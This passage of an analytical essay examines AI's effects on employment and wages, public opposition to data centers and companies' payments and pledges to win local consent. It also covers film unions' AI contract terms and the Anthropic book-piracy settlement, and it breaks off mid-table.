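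Comparing unemployment across occupations is more informative than the national rate, which can't show what AI contributed. SIEPR's economists found that since 2022 unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. If AI were responsible for much of the increase, the first figure should be higher. But someone looking for a first job has no previous occupation, so this comparison probably leaves out many of the young people among whom the payroll study found an effect.

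Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November, 71% more than in October, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, reports that employers blamed AI for 20,992 of the November cuts, more than 16 times October's figure. They had blamed AI for 142,393 cuts since January, 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

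Over those 11 months, total announced cuts fell by 41%. AI's share of them rose from about 5% to 21%, partly because employers announced fewer cuts for other reasons. The 142,393 AI cuts amount to only about 0.5% of the jobs that American employers eliminate in a normal year.

The count relies on employers' own explanations, which may be self-serving. Investors may be happier to hear that a company is automating than that it overhired during the pandemic, and SIEPR's economists suspect some companies are cutting staff to free up money for AI. Challenger and the labor-data company Lightcast say a plan that cites AI should name the work it will change, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

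Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and CFi.CN attributes the reduction to automation. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger as saying that consumer products makers and insurers are now citing AI, "not just technology companies". Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons that month, the most Challenger has recorded for the industry.

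The count also misses every employer who leaves a vacancy unfilled, which is where the payroll study finds most of the effect.

Surveys can find job losses that employers never announced. Jeffrey Dixon, the sociologist who compared job fears across rich countries, had YouGov ask 1,250 American workers in July and August whether they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports that about 3% said yes. About 6% said they had got a job that did not exist before AI, and about 9% reported a promotion related to AI.

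These answers offer some support for Cuban's optimism, but a new *kind* of job is not necessarily an additional job, since the person may have left another one to take it. Only about 40 people in the sample said they had lost a job because of AI, and some may have been guessing at their employer's reasons. Three percent of the labor force would be about five million people, more than 20 times the number of AI cuts Challenger has counted since 2023. The true figure could be almost anywhere between the two.

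AI could also harm workers by holding down their pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and measured their exposure to AI from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. They report a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The payroll study found nearly the opposite, with changes so far in employment rather than base pay.

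Edlich and Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, found the largest effect among low-paid service workers. That makes AI a less convincing explanation, because wages at the bottom had risen unusually fast after the pandemic and might have slowed anyway.

### AI is improving faster than the data arrive

Most of these figures describe the effects of outdated AI systems. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 model had succeeded on 41.3%.

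A freelance project usually comes with instructions and all the necessary files, while an employee often has to work out what the task is and get information from colleagues. Thompson says that before a company can automate a task, the AI must be capable of it, have the right information and cost less than the alternative. Privacy rules, for instance, may keep the AI from seeing a patient's records, even if it could use them well. At a success rate of 41.3%, most projects fall short, and someone has to find and redo them.

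Companies have been slow to adopt even the older systems. About 20% use AI, according to the Census Bureau survey that SIEPR's economists cite, and only 5% report any effect on employment, with as many reporting gains as losses. So AI has had little chance to displace workers at most companies. The payroll study's data also end in June, five months before Anthropic published its score. The lack of mass displacement so far is therefore only weak evidence about what will happen by 2028.

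### Jobs building and running data centers

Data centers create jobs too, mostly during construction. According to Puresource News, Goldman Sachs economists estimate that data center construction has added 212,000 jobs since 2022 and is adding about 9,000 more a month. Briggs estimates that AI is reducing monthly job growth by 10,000 to 15,000 across fields such as technology, consulting and graphic design. Construction may be making up for most of that loss in the national total, but few workers in those fields are likely to move into construction jobs.

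Krugman is more skeptical. He points out that nonresidential construction spending has been roughly flat under Trump, despite the AI boom, and says that most of the computer hardware is imported, so much of the spending creates jobs abroad. His figures don't contradict Goldman's if data centers are replacing other projects, such as the clean-energy building that the Biden administration promoted. In that case, an electrician may have moved from a battery factory to a data center, and not all of the 212,000 jobs add to total employment.

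Permanent jobs are much scarcer. Krugman cites government figures showing that employment in the category that includes data centers has fallen since November 2022. That category also covers other businesses, so data centers may have added staff while the others shrank.

The American Edge Project, a technology industry advocacy group, expects the boom to produce about 4.7 million temporary construction jobs and 697,000 permanent ones, Puresource News reports. At about 50 workers per building, which is typical in Virginia, the permanent jobs would require almost 14,000 buildings. Pew counted just over 3,000 operating data centers nationwide. The projection could be right only if the industry grew enormously, future buildings employed far more people, or the figure included jobs outside the data centers.

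One data center would replace about a tenth of the permanent jobs a town loses when a call center with 500 employees closes. It might help the town more through the property taxes it pays.

### Why a national gain can bypass a town

The growth of Chinese imports after 2000 is the best-measured American example of lasting local losses. Consumers across the country got cheaper goods, but the competition closed factories in particular places. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) compared local areas by how much their industries competed with those imports. The surge leveled off around 2010, but in 2019 the most exposed areas still had lower employment and incomes than they would have had without it.

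Relatively few people moved away, apart from immigrants and adults under 40. A laid-off factory worker may own a house that nobody wants to buy, or have parents nearby who need care. Those who stayed often stopped working. Laid-off workers also spend less in local shops, so the shops cut jobs too.

AI may not affect towns in the same way. Office jobs are more common in large cities, where a displaced worker has other employers nearby, and remote workers live in many different places. A small city that depends on call centers or insurance offices is more like a factory town.

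Losing a job to technology can also reduce a worker's earnings for years. Allmind's *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data* summarizes a Goldman Sachs study of workers displaced by technology. These workers took about a month longer to find a job than other displaced workers. Over ten years, their real earnings grew about 5 percentage points less than those of other displaced workers, and nearly 10 points less than those of people who had not been displaced. For someone who earned $50,000, the 10-point gap would be about $5,000 a year after ten years. If the gap widened evenly, the total loss would be around $25,000, compared with the $670 per displaced worker that a $10 billion fund of the kind Cuban suggested could provide.

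Fortune (2026) reports that losing a job to technology during a recession adds about three weeks of unemployment, but that younger, college-educated and urban workers lose about half as much over the decade as others. That is encouraging for young graduates, but the study followed people who already had jobs, so it can't show what happens to those whom employers never hire.

These results support the part of Cuban's post about disrupted towns, even if he is right that AI will create more jobs overall. They also support his advice to ask people what they need, since a 55-year-old claims processor and a new graduate will probably want different things. But the employment data don't yet show which towns AI will hit hardest, so a company following his advice now would have to guess where to go.

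### How much unemployment would cause a wider backlash

Axios reported that Andy Hall, a professor at Stanford's business school, predicted in the spring that a rise of two percentage points in unemployment would bring a "real populist backlash" if people blamed AI. A rise from November's 4% to 6% would put about 3.4 million more people out of work.

Goldman's forecast implies a small rise in unemployment. If AI displaced 1.5 million people a year and each was out of work for six months, about 750,000 more people would be unemployed at any time, adding 0.4 percentage points to the unemployment rate. At that pace, AI would displace 15 million people over ten years. If the same 15 million lost their jobs over three years and needed nine months to find new ones, the rate would rise by about 2.2 points. Since the total is the same in both cases, how quickly companies adopt AI may matter more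 politically than how many jobs it eventually displaces.

Hall's threshold is a judgment rather than a measured result, and the hostility in the 2026 polls developed while unemployment was low. People's beliefs about what caused layoffs could also matter more than the actual cause. In an ordinary recession, employers might blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, and the public might believe them. On the other hand, AI could keep hundreds of thousands of young people out of office jobs without pushing unemployment close to 6%, if they found other work.

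## Whether money, better terms or persuasion can win consent

Cuban told AI companies to pay for what working people ask for, and said it was too late to win them over with explanations. Companies have tried payments, promises and explanations, but mostly in places where they want to build rather than in places that AI might disrupt. Many opponents say in surveys that money or a guarantee would change their minds, but the gifts companies have made seem to have changed far fewer minds.

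### What people say their support would cost

In its June 2026 survey, the National Security Institute asked the 2,642 people who did not support a local data center to imagine a technology company negotiating a one-time tax rebate for every local resident. They then named the amount that would make them willing to say they supported the project. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% said they would need more than $1 million. Some people refused any amount.

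A county of median size has about 24,000 residents, so the rebate would cost

*$10,000 × 24,000 residents = $240 million.*

In 100 such counties it would cost $24 billion. That is at the high end of what Cuban could have meant by "billions", but the companies could afford it. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend roughly $650 billion between them that year, mostly on data centers and their equipment. The 100 rebates would add less than 4% to that. *Want an animal shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026) gives the cost of a single data center for OpenAI in Saline Township, Michigan, as $43 billion. A $240 million rebate would add about 0.6%.

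If a data center earns $2 billion over its lifetime after all other costs, as in the earlier example, the rebate would pay for itself if it raised the chance of approval by at least 12 percentage points. The cost depends heavily on where a company builds. The same rebate would cost over $4 billion in Loudoun County, which has more than 400,000 residents, and $11 million in Ellendale, North Dakota, which has 1,100. Poorer people also asked for less. The median request was $10,000 in households earning under $75,000 a year and $50,000 in those earning over $150,000, so a company looking for the cheapest consent would build in small, poor places.

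The institute does not say whether the $10,000 median includes people who refused any sum or wanted more than $1 million. This affects whether a $10,000 rebate would win the support of at least half of the residents, which a company presumably wants. Only about 17% of the sample already supported a data center. If the median covers all non-supporters, the rebate would raise support to about 59%. If it excludes the 22% who wanted more than $1 million, the rebate would satisfy only about 39% of non-supporters and raise support to about 50%. The institute also writes that most non-supporters would accept "a few thousand dollars", which is hard to reconcile with a median of $10,000.

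*Data Center Public Sentiment*, an unsigned analysis of 2,523 responses to what appears to be the same survey, shows that the median payment people wanted depends heavily on whose answers are counted. One person entered a number with 308 zeros, and another, who strongly opposed a data center, asked for minus one dollar. The analysis counted existing supporters as wanting nothing. The median was $5,000 for everyone who answered, $2,500 without the 141 people who wanted more than $1 billion, and $1,000 without the 323 who wanted more than $1 million. A few absurd answers usually have little effect on a median, but there were enough here to change it substantially.

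Nobody in the survey was making a real deal. People who treated the question as a negotiation had a reason to ask for too much, and others may have typed a billion dollars to show their disgust. Some probably chose $10,000 because it is a round number. The question also asked what would make people *say* they supported a data center, but a company may only need residents who dislike the project to stay away from the hearing.

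NorthPoint Development has made a real offer of this kind in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, proposing to give every household $10,000 if it can build a large data center there for Amazon. The average American household has about 2.5 people, so the offer comes to about $4,000 per resident, well below the survey's median. Hoplamazian reports that some residents have called the offer a bribe.

### How an offer of money can reduce support

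The best-known evidence that payment can backfire comes from Switzerland. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of Wolfenschiessen, a village under consideration as a site for storing nuclear waste. They reported in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997) that 50.8% of residents were willing to accept the waste. When they asked the same people to suppose that the Swiss parliament had decided to compensate everyone in the village, support fell to 24.6%. The offers ranged from roughly $2,000 to $6,500 per person per year, and when the researchers raised them, almost nobody who had refused changed their mind.

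Frey and Oberholzer-Gee think many residents had agreed out of a sense of duty, because the country had to put its waste somewhere. Once they were offered money, residents considered whether the deal was worth it, and many decided it wasn't. The researchers found little sign that residents took a generous offer to mean the site was more dangerous.

Payment can only weaken a sense of duty that people already have, and few Americans seem to feel one toward data centers. The Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) reports that 48% of voters would put local worries about electricity and water first even if more data centers went abroad, while 28% would make it easier to build at home. Since 65% of Americans oppose a local data center, companies have much less goodwill to lose than the Swiss authorities had. A payment is therefore less likely to halve support in a typical American county, though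 it could still offend people who haven't made up their minds.

In Osage County, Oklahoma, a volunteer fire department turned down $250,000 from Google, more than its annual budget, because of the community's concerns about a planned data center. Google also offered the county a few hundred thousand dollars a year in place of taxes. When the county commissioners objected, the company cut the county out of the tax agreement, according to Commissioner Steve Talburt. A contractor for Google later visited Talburt, asked what would smooth things over, and offered money for schools or infrastructure. Talburt declined and told Hoplamazian that the county "is not going to sell out".

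The Swiss project failed after voters across the canton of Nidwalden rejected it in 1995 and again in 2002. Most of those voters lived outside the village that would have received the compensation. An American developer who pays one town could have the same problem if the county or the state makes the decision.

Money for something the whole town uses may feel less like a bribe than cash does. The National Security Institute has run a randomized experiment to learn which local investments people prefer, with four groups of participants and questions before and after, but its overview of the project gives no results. The Rainey Center's poll offers a weaker comparison. When asked about upgrades to the local electric grid that would benefit all residents, 42% of voters said they would be more supportive, outnumbering those who became less supportive by 33 percentage points. The margin was 28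 points for a package of grid investment, charitable funds and jobs. The two questions overlapped, so voters may simply have preferred the shorter and clearer offer.

### Guarantees about water, power and AI

A developer can also offer to remove the harm. *What's in It for Me?* (Sagatelova and Becker, 2026) describes a poll by Third Way, a center-left think tank, about data centers that would use no water and pass no electricity costs on to other customers. Even on those terms, only 43% of Americans supported building them in their state, and 41% opposed it. These results are far more favorable than those for a data center in people's own area, but part of the difference probably comes from asking about the whole state.

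Other polls had similar results. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that support for statewide moratoriums weakened in an October poll when AI companies committed to paying for the electricity costs they cause and reducing local environmental damage. Davis reports that majorities in most groups support data centers whose developers train local workers or agree not to seek special tax breaks. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* found that voters supported data centers running on clean energy by a margin of 25 points, though Climate Power campaigns for clean energy and so had an interest in this result.

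A promise about AI itself also has some appeal. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 74% of voters chose a data center built with AI safety rules over one built with no rules, while 6% chose the one with no rules. But local developers often can't make that promise, because other companies train the models that run in their data centers.

These results probably overstate what guarantees would achieve in a real dispute. Climate Power (2026) also found that voters remain less supportive than average in rural counties with contentious data centers, where developers most need to persuade people. Poll respondents can also assume that the company will keep its word, but the distrust of developers that Cole describes suggests that many residents would doubt it.

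In June, Third Way and the polling firm Impact Research ran an online focus group of 100 swing voters, who raised the same objection. Most were open to new data centers if their communities actually received the benefits, but they doubted this would happen. One complained that large companies get massive tax breaks and then do not deliver the jobs. A slight majority opposed data centers even on the favorable terms from Third Way's poll. One of those who could accept them said, "Their earnings need to be shared", which is close to Cuban's argument.

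Sagatelova and Becker conclude that the opposition has less to do with AI than with anger at large corporations and government. A hundred participants are too few to establish that for the whole country. The organizers had also shown participants a video in which the broadcaster Tucker Carlson challenged Kevin O'Leary over the jobs his Utah project would create, which may have encouraged distrust. Third Way wants the United States to build more data centers, though, so it would not have hoped for these findings.

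### Whether it is too late to explain

The Rainey Center, a think tank whose write-up names no funder, thinks explanation can still work because it concluded that opposition to data centers rests on misinformation that "crumbles when voters get the facts". In May it surveyed 1,010 registered voters, of whom 29% had a favorable view of data centers and 48% an unfavorable one. It then told them that modern data centers recycle water much as car washes do, and that many reuse the same water for up to ten years. 37% said this made them more supportive, and 6% said it made them less supportive.

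The survey doesn't justify that conclusion. Many of the 37% may have been among the 29% who already liked data centers, and an opponent could become "more supportive" while still opposing them. Every participant heard the message, so there was no comparison group. People who have just read a reassuring fact also know what answer the pollster wants. A more reliable survey would give the information to a random half of participants, then ask everyone whether they supported a specific project.

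Some of the messages also made data centers sound better than they are. The most effective of eight arguments was that people had spread "a lot of lies" and that new data centers bring their own power instead of drawing from the grid, though only some do. Another question included the claim that technology companies "are required to build their own power", when the companies had only made a voluntary pledge. On that question, voters who became more supportive outnumbered those who became less supportive by 22 points, but a company could not truthfully repeat the claim.

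The same survey supports Cuban on the benefits of AI itself. Sixty percent of voters expected AI to destroy jobs, while 19% expected it to create them. The Rainey Center tried replying that AI would create jobs such as building data centers, that unemployment had stayed around 4%, and that 60% of today's jobs did not exist in 1940. These replies narrowed the gap but did not close it. By the end of the survey, 59% of voters were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its opportunities, compared with 57% near the start.

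The argument about China did little better against local worries. Only 10% of voters ranked beating China in AI first among seven priorities for data center policy, and 36% ranked it last. Protecting local land, water and natural resources came first.

A developer could still try explaining how a cooling system works, an approach Cuban didn't discuss. This seems more promising than explaining why AI is good for humanity, because people can check a claim about a town's water supply within a year or two, whereas they would have to trust a forecast that AI will eventually create enough jobs.

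Persuasion also depends on who is speaking. Third Way showed OpenAI's Sam Altman's testimony to Congress about the benefits of AI and data centers to its focus group. Most participants were unconvinced, and one said Altman was "selling his own medicine". *Data Centers Have an AI Problem* (2026), a study by Hahn and the research firm Escalent, found that data center companies are among the least credible voices on the subject, and that people trust utilities and independent organizations significantly more. A developer might therefore do better to let an independent engineer measure a site's water use and publish the results, whatever they are, than to pay for advertisements.

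### The promises companies have made

On 4 March 2026, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to cover the full cost of the new power generation they need. Keeping that promise could help households more than paying only for grid connections. But nobody can enforce the pledge, and TechSpot notes that it is unclear how far the companies will follow through.

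In the Rainey Center's survey, 56% of voters supported the pledge, and 61% wanted Congress to turn it into law, compared with 15% who thought a voluntary commitment was enough. Only 9% had heard about the signing, which makes it hard to judge how the pledge affected public opinion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to local data centers rose 12 points between a survey that began before the signing and one that ended in July. Opposition might have risen further without the pledge, or most people might never have known about it.

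Microsoft has also published a framework called "Community-First AI Infrastructure". According to TIP Strategies' *Data centers contentious infrastructure of the future* (2026), it covers electricity rates, water use, jobs, tax revenue and community investment. These subjects match residents' complaints fairly well, though a town could enforce the framework only by getting its promises into a contract. Third Way's *No Free Ride* credits Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Meta with similar promises to protect customers and invest in communities, but calls voluntary commitments "no substitute for clear rules".

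Companies have been more specific about gifts. Compass Datacenters paid $15 million for an animal shelter in Ellis County, Texas. Meta gave teachers in Richland Parish, Louisiana, $50,000 bonuses, five times what the median non-supporter in the Virginia survey asked for. The table compares some of the main promises, drawing mostly on Hoplamazian's reporting.

| Promise | Sum | Could the community enforce it? | Opposition afterward |
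|---|---|---|---|
| White House power pledge | No fixed sum | No | Up 12 points nationally |
| Settlement with Saline Township, Michigan | A few million dollars | Yes, as part of a legal settlement | Some residents still trying to stop the project |
| Recreation center in the city of Saline | $10 million | No, it was a gift | Little change, according to the mayor |
| Donation to a fire department in Osage County, Oklahoma | $250,000 | No, it was a gift | The department refused the money |
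| Payments in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania | $10,000 per household | Not yet, since they depend on approval | Some residents call it a bribe |
| Agreement with Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20 million | Yes | Unclear |

None of these communities has published surveys from before and after the offer, so the last column relies mostly on what officials and residents told a reporter. People who quietly changed their minds would be easy to miss. Companies may also make their largest offers where opposition is already strongest, which would make the offers look less effective than they are.

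### Saline, from refusal to construction

In 2025, the leaders of Saline Township voted to block the data center that OpenAI now plans to use. The developer soon sued over the zoning decision, and the township settled. Its officials negotiated a few million dollars for emergency services, farmland preservation and other local purposes. Clark and Halsey write that data center operators and landowners are also suing in many other places where residents have won.

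The township agreed to the project under threat of losing in court. The money may have made the settlement easier to accept, but the settlement isn't evidence that residents were willing to consent in exchange for money, because refusing it no longer meant the field would stay empty.

The larger gift went to the neighboring city of Saline. Once the data center was clearly going ahead, Mayor Brian Marl organized a lunch with Oracle and the other developers, showed them the city's recreation center and described the renovations he hoped to make. On the Friday evening before the groundbreaking, the companies called to offer $10 million. The city plans to spend it on locker rooms, a bigger play area, a waterfall and a lazy river.

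The gift is about 0.02% of the data center's cost. It comes to around $1,100 for each of the city's roughly 9,000 residents, about a ninth of the median price in the Virginia survey. Marl, who helped secure the gift and has no obvious reason to play down its effect, told Hoplamazian that he didn't think it was "game-changing locally". He still takes calls from, and meets with, residents who are trying to stop the project.

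The companies partly followed Cuban's advice. They visited, heard what the city wanted and paid for it. But they heard it from a mayor, and only after residents had lost their chance to refuse. A gift at that point can easily look like an attempt to quiet them. The same $10 million might have done more if the companies had offered it before the township's vote, when residents could still have refused.

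### Agreements a town can enforce

Lancaster, Pennsylvania, signed one of the first formal community benefits agreements for an American data center. In such a contract, a developer promises a locality money, jobs or limits on harm in return for its support. Lancaster's requires the developers to use only clean energy, hire locally, report every year and pay $20 million into community development funds. The annual reports let residents who don't trust a company compare what it promised with what it did.

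The Rainey Center found that 66% of voters would require data center operators to sign a community benefit agreement before construction begins. Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* also supports these agreements. Its account of the backlash resembles Cuban's in saying that worries about AI's effects on jobs, privacy and safety add to concern about wealth.

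Daniel Metzger, a legal expert at Columbia University, told Hoplamazian that American anti-bribery laws make it hard for a local government to accept benefits explicitly in exchange for approving a project. The government can more safely make a binding agreement about benefits connected to the harm the project may cause, such as limits on water and electricity use or payments for emergency services. He added that informal donations are not always enforceable.

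This is a problem for Cuban's proposal, which had little to do with the harm done by a particular building. A county could probably require a developer to pay for a fire engine that the data center may need. It would have more trouble requiring a fund for people whose office jobs AI has eliminated. The company could promise that fund as a separate gift, but the county might not be able to enforce the promise.

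Even a binding agreement can fail to deliver the benefits a town expected. Devashree Saha of the World Resources Institute told Hoplamazian that the evidence on whether these agreements lead to better outcomes is mixed, especially in smaller towns, because communities and developers rarely negotiate on equal terms. The benefits can also stop if the developer goes bankrupt or sells the project. A town can reduce that risk by taking the money before construction starts. TIP Strategies suggests that a community could instead own part of the data center's real estate and share in the returns, but its stake would lose value just when the developer was in trouble.

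Preparation also helps. In FAS's *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide for local governments, one person with experience of these negotiations advises towns to decide before a developer arrives whether they want data centers, where, and on what conditions. Towns can put many of those conditions into an ordinance, so that they apply to every developer without a separate negotiation. FAS tracked 42 such local measures on subjects like noise and the environment.

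Ellendale did none of this. Its mayor, Don Flaherty, didn't formally negotiate with the developer, Applied Digital, and admits this may have been naive. The town's tax base has still more than tripled, and residents are saving on electricity because their utility sells so much power to the data center. Flaherty hopes to pay for a new fire station and other improvements. But about 2,600 construction workers came to a town of 1,100, some rents doubled and pushed families out, and there is a constant hum at the edge of town. Flaherty thinks the benefits outweigh the worries, but families who had to leave might disagree.

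A mayor or council can agree to a data center without the consent of the people who live there. *Local Community Opposition to Data Centers Is Clear and Growing* (2026), a study of local government meetings, found that residents are systematically less supportive of data centers than officials discussing the same proposals, though contented residents rarely turn up to speak. Nearly half of the voters in the Rainey Center's survey wanted the community to have the main say, through a public vote. A developer who had to win a referendum would have a stronger reason to offer something most residents want.

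### What people ask for when companies listen

There is little sign that any large AI company has started the tour Cuban described, or set up a fund for the places that AI will disrupt. Companies do hold events near planned data centers. The Commonwealth Times' *Virginians believe data center are not ‘good neighbors’* (2026) describes a Google open house where, according to a participant named Finley-Brook, the company made claims that didn't match people's experience. "Google definitely doesn't seem to listen," she said. Hers is only one attendee's view, but an event where a company presents its own case is nearly the opposite of what Cuban proposed.

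Courtney Bernhardt, a resident of Chesterfield, Virginia, told the newspaper what she wanted from data center developers: clean energy, smaller projects that would affect fewer bodies of water, and noise monitoring. She did not ask for money. Zhang and Siddiki report in *Data centers’ neighbors weigh in on how to manage them* that people in northern Virginia also have specific wishes about how to regulate data centers.

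These people live near data centers or expect to, so they talk about noise and water. A laid-off claims processor in another state would probably ask for something else, perhaps a year's wages or help finding work. Cuban's advice to ask before paying makes sense for both, but a company that asks only where it needs a permit will mostly hear concerns about the data center itself.

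## What creative workers want from AI companies

Six months before Cuban told AI companies to ask artists what they need, he told artists that they "should LOVE AI". In a December 2025 post on X, he argued that it "allows creators to become exponentially more creative", though it won't make uncreative people creative. His reasoning, described in *Mark Cuban says AI allows ‘creators to become exponentially more creative’* (Lake, 2025), was mostly about cost. Artists could develop an idea in minutes instead of weeks, and because most content fails, cheaper failures would let them try things they couldn't afford before.

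OpenAI and Disney had just made a $1 billion deal to allow more than 200 Disney, Pixar, Marvel and Star Wars characters in Sora, OpenAI's video generator. One X user told Cuban that artists aren't looking for efficiency and that the best work sometimes happens during the process. A film concept artist said Cuban saw only "dollar signs" and ignored "theft, exploitation, and job displacement". Cuban also argued with Robert Komaniecki, a music teacher who complained that companies build AI into so much software that people end up using it whether they want to or not. When Cuban asked him to justify his view, Komaniecki quoted a consulting fee of $100,000 an hour, according to Scoop Upworthy's *Mark Cuban tried to dunk on a music teacher over AI art*, which strongly favors the teacher.

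Cuban could be right about what AI does for an individual artist but still be wrong about artists as a group. If AI lets an illustrator finish five pictures in the time one used to take, and lower prices lead clients to order twice as many pictures, clients will pay for only two fifths as many hours of illustrators' work as before.

The concept artist had also told Cuban to listen to artists instead of telling them they were wrong, and by June Cuban was giving AI companies roughly the same advice.

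### The writers' contract

The Writers Guild of America, the union for film and television writers, agreed to a four-year contract with the studios in April 2026. It keeps the protections that writers won after striking in 2023. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* describes two of them: a studio must tell writers when material it gives them contains AI work, and can't force them to use AI tools.

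The new AI clause in the Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026) requires studios to notify the union in writing if they license members' scripts to train a generative AI system. If the union asks, the studio must also meet to discuss the license, including "remuneration, if any".

Writers had hoped for more than a meeting. Before the talks, the screenwriter John August told The Hollywood Reporter that one goal was to establish that employers "must compensate us" when they use members' work to produce AI output, according to *Writers Guild Secures Four-Year Deal*, an article on the AI-written news site The Slop.

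The clause is also limited to licenses that bring the studio money from an unaffiliated company, and to AI systems that are commercially available to the public. A studio that trains an internal tool on its own scripts doesn't have to give notice. The union can't veto a license, but notice still helps writers, because they need to know about a deal before they can ask for a share of it.

More than 90% of the Writers Guild of America members who voted approved the new contract, according to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers' guild vote in favour of new contract*. But they may have had reasons other than AI for approving it. The guild's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* also projects at least $321 million in additional contributions to the union's strained health fund.

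### The actors' contract

SAG-AFTRA, the union for screen actors and other performers, won more detailed terms in a contract that runs from July 2026 to June 2030. Many concern digital replicas, computer-made copies of a performer's voice or likeness. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024) explains the rule the union won in 2023. The employer owns a replica it makes for a production, but it can't use the replica without the performer's consent and, in most cases, further payment.

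The 2026 contract closes several ways around consent, which the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out:

- **Replicas without a scan.** A producer can now build a replica from ordinary footage. The performer has the same rights over it as over one made from a body scan.
- **Altered scenes.** A producer may use a replica to alter a scene without asking again if the change fits the script. That now means a script the performer received by the last day of filming the scene, so a later rewrite doesn't count.
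- **Dubbing.** Using a replica to dub a performance into another language will require consent on productions that start filming from July 2027.
- **Strikes.** Producers can't use a replica during a strike if its use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work.

Actors can still be less than fully free to refuse a digital replica. After the 2023 deal, SAG-AFTRA told members that a producer may refuse to hire someone who won't agree to one. Producers must now have a business reason for requesting a scan, but they don't have to give it unless asked. A star can probably refuse and keep the part, but an unknown actor may not want to risk losing it.

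The main new pay rule covers replicas that the producer did not make, such as one an actor created and offers for hire. Producers could previously negotiate any price for these, but must now pay at least the union's minimum day rate, plus residuals (payments for later showings) wherever a human performance would have earned them.

Actors also worry about "synthetics", AI-generated characters that look human but don't copy any identifiable person, such as Tilly Norwood, the best known. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that people expected the union to demand a "Tilly Tax", which would make a producer who used a synthetic pay into a fund what a human actor would have earned. The studios rejected the idea because they considered their use of synthetics still hypothetical. Instead, they said they do not intend to put a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant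 additional value", even compared with a replica of a real actor. The union can take violations to arbitration and seek more than the lost wage. But nobody has defined "significant additional value", so the promise may offer little protection until an arbitrator rules on it.

On AI training, actors got the same notice and discussion as writers. Advertisers had accepted much stronger terms in 2025, including, according to SAG-AFTRA, a ban on training AI with performers' data unless they consent. DLA Piper (2025) explains that an advertiser who uses a synthetic performer alongside a human actor must pay 1.5 session fees for it, plus pension and health contributions. Replacing an actor therefore doesn't save the advertiser the actor's fee. The film studios could presumably pay a similar charge if the union had enough bargaining power to insist on it.

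### Agreements with AI companies themselves

These contracts are with studios and advertisers. They don't bind OpenAI or Anthropic as developers of AI models, so a writer can't use them to complain that either company trained on a script without permission.

SAG-AFTRA has made agreements with smaller AI companies. In January 2024 it agreed on terms with Replica Studios, which made AI voices for video games. That August it reached a deal with Narrativ, whose platform lets advertisters license copies of actors' voices. Actors decide whether to offer their voices, set a price at or above the union minimum and approve each advertisement. These deals are close to what Cuban recommended, since the artists' union negotiated directly with the AI companies rather than through a studio. But they create a new market for voices and don't compensate anyone for work that other companies have already used.

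OpenAI has not gone as far. In October 2025, after Sora users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent, it issued a joint statement with Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and the main talent agencies, and promised stronger safeguards. The statement did not include payments to artists. No large AI company appears to have agreed on a payment program with a creative union.

### Why it is hard to bypass the owners

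Cuban's advice to bypass the film and music companies makes sense because money paid to them may never reach the artists. An AI company could buy every license it needs and still leave the artists as angry as before. Under American copyright law, an employer generally owns what its employees create on the job, so Disney could license its characters to OpenAI without asking the people who drew them. Record labels also often own the recordings that musicians make for them.

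The same law makes the advice hard to follow. Screenwriters who have sold a script can't license it to OpenAI, so a company that wants a license to train on Disney's films has to deal with Disney. The company could also pay the artists, or insist that Disney pass on a fixed share, but Disney would probably respond by raising its price.

A company can bypass the owners more easily when it wants a voice or a face, because performers usually have more control over those than over the films they appear in. This is harder with novelists and freelance illustrators, most of whom have no employer to bargain with. Antitrust law generally prevents independent contractors from agreeing on prices, so an authors' group can't set a standard AI fee the way SAG-AFTRA sets a day rate. A class action is one of the few ways authors can get a collective payment.

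### What an author receives from Anthropic's $1.5 billion

Authors did this in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit over the company's downloading of pirated books. On 20 July 2026 a federal judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement, the largest sum ever recovered in a copyright infringement case. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan. Lawyers' fees, expenses, administration and awards to the three lead authors take about $122.5 million, and rights holders claimed 440,490 books, so the settlement pays

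*($1,500 million − $122.5 million) ÷ 440,490 books = about $3,127 per book.*

The author's share depends on who else has a claim to the book. The table is based on the rules and disputes described in the Authors Guild's *Important Information Regarding Anthropic Copyright Settlement Claim Notices* (2026).

| The author's situation | Author's share | Amount per book |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher had returned the rights before 10 August 2022 | 100% | $3,127 |
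| The publisher still holds the rights to an ordinary trade book | 50% | $1,564 |
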